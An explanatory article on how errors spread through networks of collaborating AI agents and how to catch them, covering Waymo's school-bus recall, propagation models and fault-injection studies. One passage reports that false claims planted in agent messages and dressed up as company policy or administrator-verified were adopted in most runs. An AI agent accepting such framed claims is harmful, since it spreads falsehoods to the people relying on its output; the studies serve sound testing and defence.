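# Detecting and correcting errors in networks of collaborating AI systems: local versus central oversight

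## What local and central correction mean

AI systems often work in groups where one system's output becomes another's input. For example, one program reads the figures off an invoice, a second adds them up, and a third writes the letter to the customer. If the first program misreads a figure, the sum and the letter will be wrong even though the other two programs worked correctly. Whoever runs the group has to find the error, stop it from spreading, and repair the program that made it. They can do this locally, at the program or point of exchange where the error occurs, or centrally, from one place that serves the whole group.

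Each AI system in such a network is a *component*, and the point at which one component's output becomes another's input is a *handoff*. The *topology* of a network is the pattern of which components receive output from which others. In a chain, each component passes its work to the next. In a star, all work goes through one hub, and in a mesh, every component can send to every other. *Local correction* means repairing one component or handoff without changing the rest of the network.

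### Copies of one recogniser, and teams of agents

Waymo is Alphabet's self-driving-car company. By late 2025 more than 3,000 of its driverless taxis carried copies of the same driving system. Some of them stopped for a school bus that was letting children on or off, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. The taxis form a network because they run the same software, even though they do not hand work to one another. A situation that causes an error in one copy will probably cause it in the others, and a change to the software changes all of them.

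Recognisers of this kind usually use a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights. These are a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Retraining means running that procedure again, with new or additional examples, to get new weights. *Central retraining* means doing this once for a model that many components share and sending the new version to all of them.

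The other kind of network is a team of agents. An *agent* is a component that runs on a language model (a neural network trained to produce text), takes steps, uses tools such as web search, and exchanges messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave such teams the work of an entry-level financial analyst. A single agent with a question about a merger worked one step at a time, searching the news, then the company filings, and so on. In a team, an *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results, split the question so that several agents could search in parallel. The average score rose from 0.349 with a single agent to 0.631 with a team.

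The same arrangement did badly on crafting tasks from the video game Minecraft, where the average fell from 0.568 to 0.282. To make one simple object, a team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the crafting was needed. So handoffs add work even when no agent makes a mistake, and a designer who uses them to catch errors has to account for that extra work.

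When copies of a recogniser run in different places, each copy makes the same mistake, whereas in a team of agents, one agent passes its mistake on and later agents build on it. A company that runs many copies of one agent team has both problems.

### Who finds the error, and where the repair goes

The word "central" can describe who finds an error or where the repair takes place, and the answers often differ.

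Local people found much of the problem with Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November 2025 to say that software updates were in place, according to a letter of complaint from the district that is now in NHTSA's files. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo, however, made the repair centrally by updating every affected vehicle.

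Detection can also be central while repair is local. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems*, considered a simple pedestrian recogniser, of the kind that fits into a small device, and a stronger neural network on a server. The stronger "teacher" classifies the same images as the "student", and the procedure records a student error wherever their answers differ. Only the student then gets a *corrector*, a small external device that recognises situations where the student is likely to err and substitutes another decision. Because the teacher's answer counts as the truth, the corrector will turn a right answer into a wrong one if the teacher is wrong.

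Face recognition in British policing shows two further combinations. All UK forces use one algorithm, from the firm Cognitec, to search the same national database of about 19 million custody photographs, and they run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test reports that when the person sought was in the database, the algorithm found them in over 99% of searches. It also reports that in some circumstances the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in the results. No single police station could easily have seen that pattern. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, responded by buying a new algorithm for all forces. A trained operator also checks every candidate match before it goes to an investigator, and can reject a wrong one on the spot.

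| | Repaired locally | Repaired centrally |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected locally** | A police operator rejects a wrong face match before it reaches the investigator | School districts record robotaxis passing stopped buses, and Waymo updates the whole fleet |
| **Detected centrally** | A server model finds the mistakes of a small pedestrian recogniser, and only that recogniser gets a corrector | A national test finds demographic errors in the police face recogniser, and the Home Office buys a replacement for all forces |

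The operator's check is local correction in a weak sense. It removes one wrong match without changing the recogniser, so the same photograph would bring up the same wrong candidate again. A lasting local repair has to change how the component responds. Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016) proposed one for a pedestrian-detecting neural network in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, adding a corrector and leaving the original weights unchanged. Their method starts from a set of labelled mistakes and works the same way whether a user of the device or a central inspector labelled them, so it belongs in the left-hand column, in either row.

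Central repair is also political, because everyone gets the same compromise. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents in which police forces successfully argued for overturning an earlier measure against the recogniser's bias, complaining that the measure produced fewer potential suspects.

### Central oversight and central retraining

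*Central oversight* means that one point monitors all of the network's traffic and can intervene while the network runs. Central retraining happens at a different time and requires different resources, but the two are easy to confuse because a single company or team may do both.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had elements of both local and central correction. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, a Waymo car with no one inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a query to Waymo's remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A human assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. By Waymo's account,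 every affected car had received the school-bus update about two months earlier.

Remote assistance is only a partial form of central oversight, since the assistant answered a question and was not watching the whole fleet. Still, the car behaved correctly at first and erred because of the assistant's answer, which shows that an overseer can also introduce errors. One case is not enough to tell whether such assistance does more good than harm. That would require knowing how often assistants give the right answer to a car that would otherwise have erred.

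Oversight also adds overhead to every task. Kim and colleagues measured the overhead of coordination relative to a single agent and found that it was 285% with an orchestrator, compared with 58% when agents worked separately and a program merely joined their outputs at the end. A mesh with no hub had an overhead of 263%, so most of the overhead seems to come from agents communicating with each other rather than from the hub. An orchestrator also plans and combines outputs, so an overseer that only watched for errors might well add less.

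Each new version in a central repair has drawbacks, and delay is a large one. In 2026 Waymo had a different problem, with how its cars drove around construction zones. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, the updates began on 16 June, and cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime, which prevented problems there but meant the cars could not be used on those roads.

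A central repair may not work. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the school-bus update was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. The regulator has not yet established why. Waymo called its remedy a software update, which is a broader term than retraining because an engineer can change a driving rule without changing any weights. The episode is therefore evidence about central repair in general, but it may not be evidence about retraining.

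### The claim that errors need local correction

The argument for correcting errors locally goes back to a group of mathematicians and engineers around Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin at the University of Leicester. In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) wrote that an AI system can succeed in real operating conditions only if somebody finds and fixes its errors "immediately and locally", inside the network of systems that work together. They argued against relying on retraining because it takes resources that may not be available when needed, could introduce new mistakes, and could damage the system's existing skills.

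These reasons built up over a couple of years. The 2016 paper on pedestrian detection mentioned only resources, namely computing power, time and access to the original training data. A user who bought a recogniser may well lack that data. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) added that nobody can always guarantee that a retrained system will outperform the old one. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024) still presents correctors as a way to fix errors as soon as someone detects them, without expensive retraining of the core model.

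The 2018 sentence comes from the introduction to a mathematical paper. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a very simple classifier can separate a system's mistakes from its correct work. This result concerns whether local repair is possible for one system. It does not compare local with central correction in a network, so the claim about networks is best treated as a hypothesis.

It is also broader than the reasons behind it. All three are objections to retraining, so they concern how to repair an error, and someone could accept them and still want a central inspector to look for errors. They do not rule out central repair either, since a company can write one corrector and send it to every copy. They also date from a time when the main alternative to a corrector was retraining. With a language-model agent, it is often easier to rewrite the text of its instructions.

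The Leicester group proposed combining local correction with central oversight. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin, 2018) sketches communities of AI systems that learn from one another, with a manager that assigns tasks according to each system's expertise. It also proposes an "ultimate auditor" to correct collective errors, which members cannot find by comparing answers because they all share them. The auditor could be a human inspector, a special AI system or the real-world consequences of decisions. Once a component had gathered enough correctors, retraining would absorb them into the component. In this scheme, local correction comes first because it is quick, and slower central work follows.

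### A running example

An invented example will help in comparing these options. None of its figures come from a real system.

A company processes documents with a chain of four agents. The extractor reads the figures off a document, the calculator works out the totals, the writer drafts a letter, and the reviewer reads the letter before it goes out. The company runs 40 copies of this chain, one for each of its offices, and each copy handles 1,000 tasks a day. That makes 160 agents and 40,000 tasks a day, with three handoffs in each task. All the agents run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions and tools.

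Suppose one office starts receiving invoices from Germany, where "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty. The extractor passes on 1.25. The calculator adds correctly but gets the wrong total, which the writer puts into a well-written letter. The reviewer compares the letter with the total and finds that they match.

The company could repair the extractor in that one office, which would affect 1,000 tasks a day and leave the other 39 chains unchanged. Or it could retrain the shared model to read German numbers. Retraining would help every office that gets German invoices, including any that start receiving them next month, but it would also change the calculators, writers and reviewers, none of which had made the original mistake. If all 40 offices already receive such invoices, local correction means making the same repair 40 times, and somebody first has to notice that the 40 complaints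 have one cause.

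## How an error spreads, and how to measure it

A job with many steps can fail often even when each step is reliable. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 100 steps are right in 0.99¹⁰⁰ of runs, or about 37%. In the document chain from the running example, four agents that are each right 99% of the time complete a run without an error 96% of the time. At 40,000 runs a day, about 1,600 still contain an error.

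The calculation assumes that nobody repairs errors. If later steps repaired half of them, the effective reliability of each step would rise to 99.5%, and about 61% of the 100-step runs would end without an error. The calculation also assumes that every error ruins the final result, but an extractor can misread a page number without changing the total.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Suppose the extractor and the reviewer run on the same model and both make errors on the same 1% of documents. Then 99% of tasks are free of error, slightly more than the 98% that independence predicts, but the reviewer misses all of the extractor's mistakes. One mistake can also cause others. This makes a failed run worse without changing how many runs are free of error, but it lowers the average reliability per step. If the 99% figure is an average that includes steps taken after an error, then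 steps taken before any error are more than 99% reliable, and the compounding formula overstates how many runs fail.

### A model of how agents adopt an error

Compounding gives one number for a whole run. It does not show which agents end up relying on a particular mistake, which depends on the network's topology. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this much as epidemiologists model an infection, following a single false claim through a team that works in rounds. An agent has *adopted* the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

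The model has four ingredients:

- sᵢ(t) is the adoption probability, the chance that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The average over all agents, S(t), is the team's error coverage.
- A is the connection matrix. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 if it does not.
- β is transmission, the chance that one agent that has adopted the claim gets one of its readers to adopt it in a single round.
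- δ is recovery, the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in a single round, for instance by correcting itself or checking an outside source.

The probabilities for the next round follow from this equation:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t))]

The part before the plus sign covers agents that already had the error and kept it, and the part after it covers agents that newly pick it up. The product is the chance that none of the agents an agent reads passes the error to it, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does.

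Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to their own mesh. In a mesh of five agents with these values, if one agent is certainly wrong and the other four are certainly right, coverage starts at 20%. After one round, the wrong agent still holds the error with probability 0.975, and each of the others has adopted it with probability 0.37. Coverage is then (0.975 + 4 × 0.37) / 5, or 49%. In the second round, each of the four reads the agent that started with the error and three others that may now have it too. The probability that each has adopted the error rises to 0.73, and coverage reaches 78%. Over further rounds, coverage levels off at about 97%.

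The same equation shows that one local repair can do little in a mesh. Five agents have 20 handoffs between them. If the designer completely blocks one of the four handoffs out of the wrong agent, coverage after two rounds is 68% instead of 78%, because the protected agent can still receive the error from the other three. In a one-way chain, blocking a single handoff protects every agent after it.

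While an error is still rare, the equation simplifies. Each round multiplies coverage by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the connection matrix, the factor by which exposure grows per round when messages keep circulating through the team. The error therefore grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ.

In the five-agent mesh, each agent reads the other four, so ρ(A) = 4 and βρ(A) is 1.48, while the recovery rate δ is 0.025. The transmission rate β would have to fall below 0.00625 for the error to die out by itself. A designer can lower β by making each agent less ready to accept what it reads, or raise δ by getting agents to recheck their own earlier work.

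Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by running five agents for five rounds, 20 times in each topology, with a random codeword in place of a false claim. An agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. The fitted curves lie close to the data, but this is weak evidence for the model because each fit adjusts two numbers to match only four points. The experiment also measured copying more than belief, since a codeword makes no claim for an agent to doubt. When they fitted the model to records of real attacks, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

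The fitted transmission, β, also varied with the topology, from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain. β is supposed to describe how susceptible the agents are, since A already accounts for the topology. Because of this variation, a company could not measure β in one arrangement and use it to predict how errors would spread in another.

### Errors travel down chains that fail the growth condition

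Errors can spread down a one-way chain of agents even though the chain never meets the growth condition. In such a chain, ρ(A) is zero because an error that reaches the last agent can't spread any further. βρ(A) is therefore also zero and can't exceed δ, however readily the agents believe one another. The appendix to *From Spark to Fire* confirms that the chain in the codeword experiment was strictly one-way, and coverage there still reached 92%.

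A designer can use the condition to tell whether an error will keep growing as messages circulate, but not whether it will spread through a chain, where messages don't circulate. In a chain, the error only has to survive a single trip. If each of the three handoffs in the document chain passed on a misread figure with probability 0.92, the figure would reach the reviewer 78% of the time. Xie and colleagues report margins for the growth condition only for stars and meshes, and they call the resulting risk indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

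Another limit is that ρ(A) counts feedback only as a risk. If the reviewer can send a letter back to the writer, ρ(A) rises from 0 to 1, and by this measure the chain becomes more dangerous, even though sending work back is also how a reviewer gets an error fixed. The model can include that benefit only through a higher δ, which somebody has to measure separately.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the problem by following errors along the paths a run takes. They treat each call to an agent as a separate point and unfold any feedback rounds in order, so that every run becomes a one-way graph with a longest path. If W describes how strongly a change in one output alters the next, then W² covers paths of two handoffs, W³ covers paths of three, and so on. Summing these terms up to the length of the longest path gives the total effect at the end of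 the run. This method requires no condition about long-run growth and gives a sensible answer for a chain.

To estimate W, the researchers run the same task twice, once normally and once with an error added, and a separate language model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. They fit two maps for each agent. One predicts how changes in upstream messages alter the agent's input, and the other predicts how a changed input alters its output. Combining these local measurements gave a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effects measured at the end of the workflow, averaged over three base models, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the end result directly. This is decent evidence that measurements of individual agents can predict how a whole team will respond, at least in workflows similar to those used for the fitting.

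*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) partly answers how much of the network such a prediction needs to cover. Its method estimates the chance that each agent is wrong, learning separate effects for correct and incorrect senders and passing the estimates down the graph. In sequential systems, tracking risk over several steps added 0.03 to the AUROC, which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk than a randomly chosen correct output. This small gain suggests that an agent and its immediate senders already provide much of the evidence available for predicting errors. That is encouraging for local detection, although the study also found that the value of longer tracking depends on how information flows through the team.

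### Where the error starts, and when someone intervenes

Xie and colleagues also tested six popular software frameworks for building agent teams, two each for chains, stars and meshes, with three or four agents per team. They planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in the first agent's standing instructions. Every agent adopted the notice in five of the six teams, and adoption averaged 89.2% in the sixth, a chain built with LangChain. Agents with a reviewing role did not reliably stop the spread. The error moved down the chains one agent at a time, reached all the workers in a star once the hub had adopted it, and spread throughout the meshes within three message steps.

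However, these figures are probably inflated, because an agent's standing instructions carry a lot of authority. In later experiments, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims through ordinary messages and checked whether the team's final product contained them. A false claim stated on its own almost never reached the final product, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did in 46.7% of runs. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, the rate rose to between 85% and 100% in most settings outside CrewAI, one of the two star frameworks.

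It is unclear which of these cases an everyday mistake resembles. The calculator in the document chain is instructed to add up whatever the extractor sends, so it will probably accept 1.25 as readily as it would accept a policy. An agent comparing several sources has more reason to question the figure.

In the two star frameworks, an error spread much further when it started at the hub. Planting the notice there led to 100% infection in both, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it was planted in a worker. The mathematical model predicts a much smaller difference in the same direction. For a star with a hub and three workers, an error that starts at the hub should have about 1.7 times the early influence of one that starts at a worker, whereas the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. One likely reason is that the model gives every agent the same β, while a real supervisor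 may be less likely to accept what a worker tells it than a worker is to accept what the supervisor says.

There may also be a simpler explanation. In a team of four, one infected worker is already 25% of the agents. If the reported figures are shares of agents, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the worker itself often failed to repeat the planted notice, so the hub often had nothing to filter out.

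Stars and hierarchies can still do well when the fault is in a subordinate agent. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced mistakes into agents' responses across six systems and four tasks. Teams in which one agent directs two others that also talk to each other lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two structures. This fits the hub results if the top agent can discard its subordinates' bad work. The result also means that a single resilience score for a topology can hide its worst case.

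The effect of timing is harder to judge from the evidence. Xie and colleagues argue that late corrections face more resistance because the team has already built on the error. They counted "polluted rounds", the amount of erroneous context that had built up before an intervention, and found 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But the count runs only up to the intervention, so it rises almost by definition when the intervention comes later. To test for resistance, someone would have to apply the same correction at different steps and record how often the team accepted it. The counts do indicate how much work a late repair has to undo. Someone who finds the German invoice error at the extractor has one figure to fix, but someone who finds it after the letter has been drafted also has to fix a total and a paragraph.

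### Two studies of chains that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 followed errors down chains of agents and came to what look like opposite conclusions. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that errors became harder to detect at each stage. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that later agents reduced them. (A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support.)

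Singh and Pawar built a chain much like the one in the running example. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent with itself. Each agent sees only the text from the agent before it. A program altered 346 figures across 140 questions immediately after the first stage, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In one example, it changed Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst computed an 8.3% increase from the altered figure, the writer attributed the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approved the text.

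A GPT-4o model without access to the correct figures then checked each stage's output for suspicious claims. It caught 72.0% of the planted errors after the researcher's stage, 60.4% after the analyst's, 53.2% after the writer's and 50.9% after the reviewer's. The detection rate of a simple program that compared numbers with the reference data fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. In the final reports, both methods missed 23.7% of the errors. Most of the decline in detection came early, as plain figures were turned into calculations and then into prose, and the reviewer's stage made little difference.

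GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably catch more. The best of the other models Singh and Pawar tried, a version of Qwen3.5, caught 87.0% at the first stage. But without the source, even a strong model has trouble spotting a wrong number that looks reasonable. Depending on the model, they caught 71% to 98% of altered percentages, which often looked absurd, and 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts.

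Part of the decline may have occurred because later agents left out the wrong figures, which a detector then could not flag. In a separate experiment with a different model and no checks, Singh and Pawar found the altered figures at the end of the chain in only 60.7% of cases. If something similar happened in the detection experiment, some of the errors that the detectors missed were no longer in the text. Their consequences could still remain, since a report can omit the false cost and keep the 8.3% increase.

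The checks in the paper weren't independent either, although its compounding formula treats them as if they were. The number-matching program, placed at each of the three handoffs, missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors. If those misses were independent, 10.6% of errors would get past all three checks, but by the paper's count 23.1% did. An error that the program missed at one handoff was more likely than average to get past it at the next, which makes sense because the same program was looking for the same thing each time.

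*Hallucination Cascade* studied errors that agents made on their own, rather than planted errors, in its 500 main runs. Chains of two or three agents answered questions on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire, and every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split each answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), combining a comparison against reference facts with a language model's judgement. Along the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

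Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, which is odd if the agents were only correcting mistakes. What happened to individual claims partly explains the drop. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% became more wrong. Another 11.4% disappeared, and in 3.8% of cases an agent made a correct claim worse or removed it needlessly. Because the score is an average over the remaining claims, deleting a doubtful claim improves it just as correcting the claim would. In the study's comparison, a single agent had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain but better factual accuracy, at 0.792.

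The main experiment also appears to have kept the models in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, because the averages reported for each model match those for each position. The improvement along the chain could therefore come from the third model being more cautious than the first. Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order in a further comparison, where chains ending with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.42 in first place, so it did better when it had other answers to work from. As a rough estimate, a little over half of the reported fall comes from working in a chain and the rest from the choice of the last model.

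| | Singh and Pawar | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the errors** | A program alters correct figures | The models make their own mistakes |
| **What each agent sees** | Only the previous agent's text | The question and all earlier answers |
| **Job of the later agents** | Turn the material into something else | Improve an answer to the same question |
| **What the study measures** | Whether a detector finds a known error | How well supported the remaining claims are, on average |
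| **Main result** | Detection falls from 72.0% to 50.9% | Score falls from 0.422 to 0.272 |

So the two results are compatible. Agents that answer the same general question in turn can draw on what they learned in training, and an agent that knows where photosynthesis happens can correct one that does not. But a writer cannot work out Boeing's costs in a particular year from general knowledge, and if the filing is not passed on after the first stage, the later agents have nothing to check the figure against. The document chain has the same problem with its German invoices. A reviewer who received the original invoice as well as the total would have a chance of noticing the mistake.

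Neither study varied access to the source while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation is only an inference. *Hallucination Cascade* announces runs with planted errors but reports no results from them. Those results would have made the comparison easier.

### What goes wrong without any planted error

Planted errors show how a team handles mistakes that a researcher thought of. Researchers have to read records of ordinary runs to learn which mistakes occur without being planted. The main effort of this kind is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by Cemri and colleagues, which Meiklejohn (2026) summarises in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*. MAST draws on more than 1,600 traces (step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks. Between 41% and 87% of tasks failed, depending on the framework.

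The taxonomy sorts the failures into 14 types. The most common are repeating a completed step (15.7%), acting inconsistently with the agent's own reasoning (13.2%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%) and disobeying the task description (11.8%). About 44% of the failures come from how the system was designed and instructed, 32% from how agents work together, and 24% from how work is checked. The checking failures include wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) and stopping too early (6.2%).

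This list has no separate category for errors that pass from one agent to the next, and several of the common types, such as repeated steps, waste effort without spreading a false claim. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often errors spread, but they are more useful for deciding where to make repairs. Meiklejohn argues that better instructions can fix many of the design failures, but that failures between agents need structural changes because each agent lacks a good picture of what the others need to know. If so, many design failures can be corrected locally, but repairing one agent will often not be enough to fix a failure between two.

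### Planting errors on purpose

Engineers have long tested computer systems by *fault injection*, which means introducing a known fault and watching what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, explains that testers do this because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. Testers also know where an injected fault started, so they can see exactly how far it travelled. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes combining fault injection with MAST, using the 14 failure types as a checklist of faults to introduce at the points where one agent delegates work to another.

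A fault-injection test needs good controls, because agents' answers vary from run to run and change in response to almost any extra text. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies teams in which no agent intends harm. One agent in a debate receives a false passage as background information, with no hint that it may be wrong. In the control conditions, the passage is true and relevant, true and irrelevant, false but about another question, or filler of the same length. Comparing these conditions separates the effect of the falsehood from the effect of having more to read.

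The study defines an *adoption rate* as the chance that an agent that disagreed with a colleague in one turn holds that colleague's answer in the next. It calculates this rate separately for misinformed and ordinary colleagues. The rate for ordinary colleagues is a baseline for how often agents adopt anyone's answer. The adoption rate is close to β in the spread model, but the baseline makes it more informative, since a high β could mean either that the false claim was persuasive or that the agents were agreeable.

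In *MAS-FIRE*, the broadest injection study so far, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) defined 15 types of fault: eight inside a single agent (such as a false fact, a lost memory or the wrong choice of tool) and seven between agents (such as contradictory instructions or messages that go round in a loop). They injected these faults in three ways: changing an agent's instructions, intercepting and rewriting its output, and sending messages to the wrong place or too many times.

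They then calculated four measures. In an invented example, the company repeats 200 tasks that the document chain handled correctly, this time with a wrong total inserted after the calculator. The letter still comes out right in 60 of them, so the *robustness score* is 60/200, or 30%. In 80 tasks some agent noticed a problem and reacted, an *occurrence rate* of 40%. The reaction fixed the total in 60 of those 80, a *local success rate* of 75%. Only 50 of the 80 ended with a correct letter, a final *success rate* of 62.5%. In the other ten cases where the total was fixed, the letter was still wrong, perhaps because the writer had already used the old figure elsewhere. The gap between local and final success matters to anyone relying on local correction because it shows how often an agent fixes an error but the final result is still wrong.

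Jia and colleagues applied the method to three systems, each with two models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles, Table-Critic answers questions about tables with a judge that can send work back, and Camel has two agents that shop on a simulated website. When the planted fault was an unworkable plan, MetaGPT's robustness score fell as low as 43.8%, while Table-Critic's stayed above 89%. When important information went missing, Camel scored about 67% and MetaGPT over 90%, because MetaGPT's agents could look up earlier messages in a shared pool. This supports the idea that later agents recover better when they can return to the original material.

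The comparison between systems is only suggestive, since each one did a different kind of task. Camel also completed just 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 before anyone planted a fault. Each result comes from a single trial, and a system that unreliable would fail some of the tasks it had completed if it tried them again without a fault. Repeating the fault-free runs would show how much of each drop the fault caused.

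Faults in message delivery did little damage. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when messages were duplicated or misdirected, because ordinary program code filtered them out. Faults in the instructions did the most damage. MetaGPT's robustness score fell to zero under a fault called Blind Trust, in which an agent is told to accept another agent's work without checking it and then receives work that contains an error.

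In Table-Critic, the effect of Blind Trust depended on the model. The team kept 6.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the bad instruction and let the errors through, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. Disobedience is not a reliable safeguard, and newer models may behave differently. But the result shows a risk in replacing a shared model throughout a network. GPT-5 did better on every one of these tasks when nothing was wrong, and a company that upgraded from DeepSeek-V3 for that reason would have removed the only thing that was catching this error.

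## Checking work at each handoff

An error is easiest to stop at the handoff where it first appears, before another agent builds on it. A check examines one message, sometimes with the material it is based on, and either passes the message on or sends it back. A designer can use ordinary code, compare the message with outside evidence, ask another agent to review it, ask the same agent to look again, or have several agents do the work and vote. A check is usually stronger when its mistakes have little in common with those of the agent it checks, so this list starts with ordinary code and ends with agreement among copies of one model.

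### Tests and format rules

A short program can check, without a language model, that an amount is a number, that generated code passes its tests, or that the lines of an invoice add up to its total. Such a check takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and isn't affected by confident wording.

A rule-based check catches only the errors that somebody described in advance. In the document chain, 1.25 is a valid number, so a format rule accepts it. The rule about totals can also miss the mistake if the extractor misreads every figure on the invoice in the same way, because 1.250 and 2.500 become 1.25 and 2.5, which add up to the misread total of 3.75. A narrower rule could stop any amount on a German document that has a full stop followed by exactly three digits, but the company would probably write that rule only after the first complaint.

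A fixed handoff format can help even when it involves little checking of the content. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works through the task and a critic revises the result. In one version, each agent simply received the previous answer. In the other, a structured handoff validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format. With the structured handoff, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 77.2% on exam questions for three copies of GPT-4o, and from 61.4% to 97.6% on programming questions for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Neither team improved on logic puzzles. The structured version also seems to have given the agents clearer roles, so the format may not explain all of the gain. It cost two to three times as much as a single model.

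### Comparison with outside evidence

A message can have the right form and still be false. To catch this, a check needs a source that the agent did not write, such as the original document, a database or a measurement. In Singh and Pawar's chain, a simple program with access to the reference figures caught more planted errors than GPT-4o did without them. The document company could compare each invoice with the purchase order. A program could then detect that an invoice for €1.25 does not match an order for €1,250, even if it had no rules for German punctuation.

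This kind of check can verify only the claims that the evidence covers. The purchase order contains the price but not the reason for a late delivery, so the writer could still invent a reason. The second reading also has to be independent of the first. A reviewer that opens the original invoice but runs on the same model as the extractor may repeat the extractor's mistake of reading 1.250 as 1.25.

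An error in evidence that every agent shares can mislead them all, so five agents that have read the same wrong report do not provide five independent checks on it. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* examines this problem in a simulated market by varying the fraction of retrieved documents that the trading agents have in common.

### Review by another agent

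An agent can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a letter that promises a refund although the customer owes money. It also makes mistakes of its own, in both directions. Suppose that 5% of the 1,000 letters an office writes each day are wrong, and that the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong letters but also rejects 5% of the good ones. It rejects 40 of the 50 wrong letters and passes 10. Of the 950 good letters it rejects 47.5 on average and passes 902.5. Therefore:

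- 40 of its 87.5 rejections are right, or about 46%.
- 10 of the 912.5 letters it passes are still wrong, or about 1.1%.

The reviewer cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.1%, but more than half of its rejections are *false alarms*, meaning correct work that a check wrongly treats as an error. The share of false alarms rises as the writer makes fewer errors. If 1% of letters are wrong, only 14% of the same reviewer's rejections are right, and staff who see six false alarms for every real error will be tempted to approve rejected letters without checking them properly. If the company put such a reviewer at all three handoffs in all 40 offices, and 5% of messages were wrong at each handoff, it would have to handle about 10,500 rejections a day, 5,700 of them false alarms.

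The effect of a rejection depends on what happens next. A second attempt will probably fix a random slip by the writer, but an extractor that cannot read German numbers will produce the same figure again.

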